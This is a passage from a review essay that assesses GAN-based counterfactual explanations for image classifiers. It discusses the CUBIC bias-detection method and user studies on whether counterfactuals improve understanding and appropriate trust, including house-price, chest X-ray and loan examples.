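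The preprint doesn't compare its three-objective search with other ways of generating counterfactuals, so it can't show that the search finds biases a simpler method would miss. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, 2021) was already available and was an obvious candidate for comparison. It also used a GAN to show which visual attributes affect a classifier, but it included the audited classifier in the GAN's training, whereas the preprint leaves it out. Including the classifier tends to give the generator controls for the features that matter to that classifier, and a search then finds them automatically. Running both methods on the same face classifier would have been a good test of whether leaving the classifier out is worthwhile.

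### A later search for bias without labelled attributes

Díaz-Rodríguez returned to concept-based bias with a different group of coauthors in *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025). Labelling every picture in a dataset for every feature that might cause bias takes far too much work, so their method does without those labels. It produces a ranked list of words and phrases, and doesn't use a GAN, evolutionary search or counterfactual images.

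CUBIC relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers in a shared space, so that a photograph and its caption have similar lists. The classifier it examines must be a simple one built on CLIP's image network. This classifier draws a flat boundary through the shared space, with one class on each side. It gives similar answers for a picture and a description of that picture, so the authors can probe it with words.

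Suppose it sorts faces into those with and without glasses, and the question is whether blonde hair influences it. CUBIC compares CLIP's numbers for the text "person" with its numbers for "person, blonde" and checks whether the difference points across the boundary:

$$\cos \alpha = \mathbf{n} \cdot \frac{f(\text{person, blonde}) - f(\text{person})}{\lVert f(\text{person, blonde}) - f(\text{person}) \rVert}$$

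Here $f$ is CLIP's text network and $\mathbf{n}$ is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary and pointing towards one class, say "glasses". A score of 1 would mean that adding "blonde" moves the description straight towards "glasses", −1 that it moves the description straight away from "glasses", and 0 that it moves the description parallel to the boundary.

Díaz-Rodríguez and coauthors repeat this for about 160,000 concepts taken from image captions. Some concepts should score high, as "sunglasses" should for "glasses", so a language model filters out those that belong to the task. The concepts left at the extremes of the ranking are the suspected biases.

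To test CUBIC, Méndez and colleagues built more than 4,000 biased datasets from CelebA by removing pictures until an attribute and a class occurred together more often than they should. They used CelebA's attribute labels to measure which concept most affected each trained classifier, and checked whether CUBIC ranked that concept near the top. They compared CUBIC with two earlier methods, DrML and B2T. DrML also works through text but needs a list of candidate concepts from the user. B2T doesn't need a list, but it looks for keywords in the captions of misclassified pictures, so it depends on the classifier having made mistakes that reveal the bias.

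| Setting (CelebA) | Method | In top 1 | In top 3 | In top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates given | DrML | 27.2% | 49.4% | 67.0% |
| Candidates given | CUBIC | 31.1% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| No candidates | B2T | 4.4% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| No candidates | CUBIC | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.3% |

CUBIC outperformed DrML by a modest margin and B2T by a large one. B2T was at a disadvantage because the test pictures came from the same biased selection as the training pictures. In the most extreme datasets, the attribute always accompanied the class, so there were no counterexamples for the classifier to get wrong. CUBIC is meant for this situation, which does occur in practice. However, without a list of candidates, CUBIC's first choice was wrong in almost four cases out of five.

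The results are less clear on Waterbirds, a collection in which the background can reveal the type of bird. With only two candidate backgrounds, CUBIC and DrML were both always right. Without candidates, B2T beat CUBIC on first choices by 33.3% to 29.2%, while CUBIC was ahead on the top three and top five. The difference on first choices is a single case, because there were only 12 datasets with two classes each.

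The score is better for comparing classifiers than for measuring how biased each one is. In almost 80% of cases on CelebA, its ranking of classifiers by their bias towards a concept correlated at above 0.95 with the measured ranking. But one Waterbirds classifier with a measured bias of −11.4, on a scale from −100 to 100, scored −0.002, while another with a bias of only 2.1 scored 0.045. A score near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier is unbiased, and Méndez and colleagues say that converting the score into an amount of bias is an open problem.

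CUBIC is also unlikely to detect features that CLIP represents poorly, and such features are likely in specialised fields such as medical imaging. The method so far handles only two classes, and it needs the weights of the classifier's final layer as well as CLIP's text network. It couldn't have been used to audit the six classifiers in the preprint, because none of them was built on CLIP.

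## Whether better counterfactuals earn users' trust

### The argument from counterfactuals to trust

Del Ser and colleagues start from the idea that people get to know an unfamiliar process by asking what would have changed its outcome. Someone whose bread keeps burning, for example, might ask whether it would have burned on a lower shelf. Similarly, the user of a classifier can ask whether it would still have labelled a face male if the hair were blonde. People can't work out the answer themselves with photographs, so the GAN generates a picture that shows it. If the picture looks real, someone with no computer science training can understand it, and after seeing several such pictures will know roughly where the model's answers change. This knowledge, they conclude, "empowers non-expert users and improves their trust in the model's output".

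The last step of the argument, from understanding a model to trusting it, is the weakest. Learning a model's limits could just as well make someone trust it less. A man who discovers that dyeing his hair would make the classifier label him a woman understands the classifier better, but has good reason to rely on it less.

The two abstracts also differ on what the experiments achieved. According to the preprint's abstract, the experiments produced counterfactuals that agree with intuition, "increasing the trustworthiness of the user", which presumably means the user's trust. In the journal abstract, Del Ser and colleagues no longer list greater trust among the results, which is more accurate because the experiments had no human participants. In the preprint's conclusion, they leave making the counterfactuals easier to understand, using "cognitive feedback" from their audience, to future work.

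### What "trustworthy" describes

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) define trust as a user's belief that an AI will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trustworthiness is the AI's actual ability to help. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting a recommendation, and it can be appropriate or not.

The distinction matters because more trust is an improvement only for people who have too little of it, as their experiments with doctors show. The doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms and then saw the advice of a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. Where the AI contradicted a doctor's diagnosis, doctors accepted 26% of its mistakes when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

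The journal article's title calls the *explanations* trustworthy. An explanation deserves trust if it describes the model accurately. The counterfactual method has one strength here, because the audited model did give the altered picture its new output, and anyone who can query the model can check this. But the method can't guarantee that the viewer will identify the right cause, since the generator may have changed more than the hair.

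Realistic images can help people accept an explanation, as a test of *MiMICRI* illustrates. This tool explains classifiers of heart scans by recombining parts of different images. One medical expert objected that the result is "not what a real person looks like", but did not object to the underlying idea. The tool's developers took this as a warning that an explanation can itself be a source of error. They also wrote that explaining a model does not, and should not, necessarily make people trust it more.

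The word "trustworthy" can also describe the *model*, but explaining a model doesn't make it more reliable. A developer has to act on the explanation, as in the 2020 retraining of the face classifier. Three of the counterfactual paper's authors, Del Ser, Herrera and Holzinger, later coauthored *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024), which says it is widely acknowledged that explainability alone is not enough for trustworthiness.

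The method can give users better reasons to trust or distrust a model. If users trusted the face classifier less after seeing the blonde counterfactuals, that would be a success. Experiments are needed to test whether people do adjust their trust in this way.

### Tests with houses and other lists of features

Such experiments are rare. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users. Only 7% had user studies that addressed the method's particular properties, so there was little evidence on whether one method's counterfactuals are better for people than another's.

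Keane and colleagues also complain that researchers mostly rely on intuition to call their counterfactuals plausible, then support the claim with a computed score based on the same intuition. For example, researchers count a generative method's results as plausible because they fit the distribution of the data. The same objection applies to the discriminator's score in the preprint. In experiments that Keane and colleagues cite, people preferred counterfactuals that changed two or three features to those that changed one, contrary to researchers' often-held intuition that the fewest changes are best.

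Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether the form of a counterfactual matters. They recruited 236 people online to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of an AI, and randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

- no explanation;
- importance scores, which show how much each feature, such as living area, contributed to the AI's estimate;
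- a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changes that would lower the AI's estimate by 50,000;
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single value.

The experiment had three rounds. In the first, participants saw 20 houses with the AI's estimate and an explanation, if their group received one, and guessed each house's true price. People given interval counterfactuals guessed significantly more accurately than people given no explanation. People given point counterfactuals also did somewhat better, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

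In the second round, participants saw 20 more houses without the AI's estimate or an explanation, and had to predict both the true price and the AI's estimate. No group did significantly better than the others. Del Ser and his coauthors expect counterfactuals to teach people how a model behaves, but here even the interval counterfactuals, which had helped people use the AI's estimates when they could see them, didn't measurably help them predict its estimates for new houses.

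The third round measured trust by how often participants relied on the AI. For each of 30 houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it, and better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. When they could see all ten features of a house, people in the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than people who had received no explanations. People in the point and importance-score groups did not. In half of the trials, the researchers hid three features. Participants in every group then chose the AI most of the time, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

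Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are better than the other explanations, which goes further than their results support. Only the interval group differed significantly from the group with no explanation, but the explanation types didn't differ significantly from one another. Point counterfactuals may also have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

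Relying more on the AI was probably sensible here, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed it. But the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, which they acknowledge they would need to do to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. An explanation that made people choose the AI more often regardless of the AI's accuracy could have produced the same result.

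The earlier studies that Röber and colleagues review had mixed results. Several found that point counterfactuals improved people's performance on a task, while others found no improvement. Two of the studies they cite found an increase in trust and two did not. People have more consistently rated the explanations as useful or satisfying. This calls for caution, because most studies have measured trust by asking people about it, and people may like an explanation that hasn't taught them much.

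*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports one of the more positive results. In two experiments, participants learned what would have made a model more or less confident in its answer, and both their understanding of the model and their trust in it improved. The researchers left open whether such explanations also lead to better decisions.

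User feedback, which the preprint left for future work, may also help. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of User Feedback in Enhancing Understanding and Trust*, compared two methods, UFCE and DiCE, on a game-like website. UFCE takes user feedback into account when generating counterfactuals. Participants who received its explanations performed better, understood more and reported more satisfaction and trust. They also followed its suggestions significantly more often than participants in the DiCE group followed theirs. The sample was small, though. The analysis included 70 of the 101 participants, and 24 of those were in the control group, leaving 46 across the two methods.

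### Tests with images

Studies with house prices and other readable features don't establish whether better counterfactuals earn users' trust when the data are images. A table can list which values changed, but people comparing two pictures first have to notice the difference and then decide which part of it affected the classifier's output.

Mertes and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing the method of Del Ser and his coauthors. They developed *GANterfactual*, which also uses a GAN to make counterfactual images. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and recruited 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. One group saw counterfactual X-rays. A second group saw the output of LRP and a third saw that of LIME, two common tools that highlight the areas of an image that influenced the classifier. Each participant had to predict the classifier's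 answer for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified.

The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers more accurately than either of the other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations. But the task gave them an advantage because they could look at the counterfactual while predicting. A counterfactual normally shows the opposite class, so an X-ray that became clearer suggested that the classifier had classified the original as "pneumonia". This may partly explain why the result looks so much better than the second round with the houses, where participants had no explanation to consult. What participants wrote afterwards is better evidence of learning. The counterfactual group was more likely to recognise that the classifier relied on cloudy areas in the lungs, while many in the other groups named nearby organs or regions.

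The results for trust were weaker. The counterfactual group trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did. Mertes and colleagues note that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified, because that group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it much less. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether counterfactuals raised trust. It also used a GAN whose training included the classifier and tested only one kind of visible change, so the results may not carry over to faces or cathedrals.

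Experts may react differently. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 of a classifier's disease predictions, half of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated each prediction once with conventional heatmaps and once with a short video that gradually removed the features the classifier had used. The videos raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points but made no significant difference to confidence in wrong ones, when ideally they would have lowered it.

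Some individual videos were more revealing than these averages suggest, and they show that a good counterfactual can give an expert a reason to trust the model less. In one type of error, the classifier mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for an abnormal mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was recognising collapsed lungs by the chest tubes doctors use to treat them.

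There is also evidence that choosing edits automatically can make a counterfactual less useful. In the experiments in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021), participants predicted whether a model would correctly answer questions about pictures. Counterfactual images from a GAN helped almost as much as real photographs when people had marked which parts of the picture were relevant. When the researchers used the model's own attention values to choose what to remove, the images gave no significant benefit over seeing no examples. Del Ser and his coauthors also let a computer choose the edits, although named attributes give it more human guidance than a list of pixels would.

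### The risk of misleading explanations

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 participants in which people who saw explanations with no useful information were worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanations.

An explanation can also mislead without being false. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less. This is true, but the bank withholds another counterfactual: the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. She may believe that she understands the decision and that it was fair. Martens and colleagues warn that this illusion of understanding, combined with the tendency to defer to machines, can lead people to follow bad advice.

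In medical imaging, far fewer studies have examined this danger than have examined trust. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated many kinds of explanations. Only a few of the studies included counterfactuals. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from following a mistaken AI. Two found that they did, two found harm, and the others found no effect or a mixed one. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that researchers had chosen because the AI got them wrong.

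Del Ser and his coauthors could reply that their method returns a set of counterfactuals, each with three scores. They argue that such a set lets people examine a model's limits from several sides. A user has some reason to rely on the model for ordinary photographs if only drastic and implausible edits change the label, but should be more careful if a small, realistic edit is enough. A full set would also make it harder for the bank to hide the effect of gender.

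That protection depends on who controls the set. Whoever runs the search decides which attributes it may change, so a bank could leave out gender. Someone also has to choose which results to show, as the authors did when they printed eight of the hundred shoes. The advice to relax when only implausible edits work depends on how accurately the discriminator scores plausibility.

Some evidence suggests that seeing the other side of a case can help. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons to doubt the AI's advice when their trust was high and reasons to accept it when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Clinicians also saw contrasting explanations in one of the two studies with a good safety result in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. But people in these studies weighed arguments for and against a piece of advice, which is a different task from interpreting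 dozens of altered faces and their scores.

The reply remains untested, since the preprint reports no test of it and Röber and colleagues leave sets of counterfactuals to future research. They also point out that some methods for making such sets don't guarantee that every member changes the model's output. The Pareto front doesn't guarantee this either. The experiment by Suffian and colleagues included DiCE, which can return several counterfactuals, but compared it with a method that differs in other ways too. A proper test would show some people one counterfactual and others a set from the same search, and score their trust separately for cases where the classifier is right and where it is wrong. The experiments in *CX-ToM* (2021) already scored justified trust and justified distrust separately in image recognition, but they compared explanations of a different kind.
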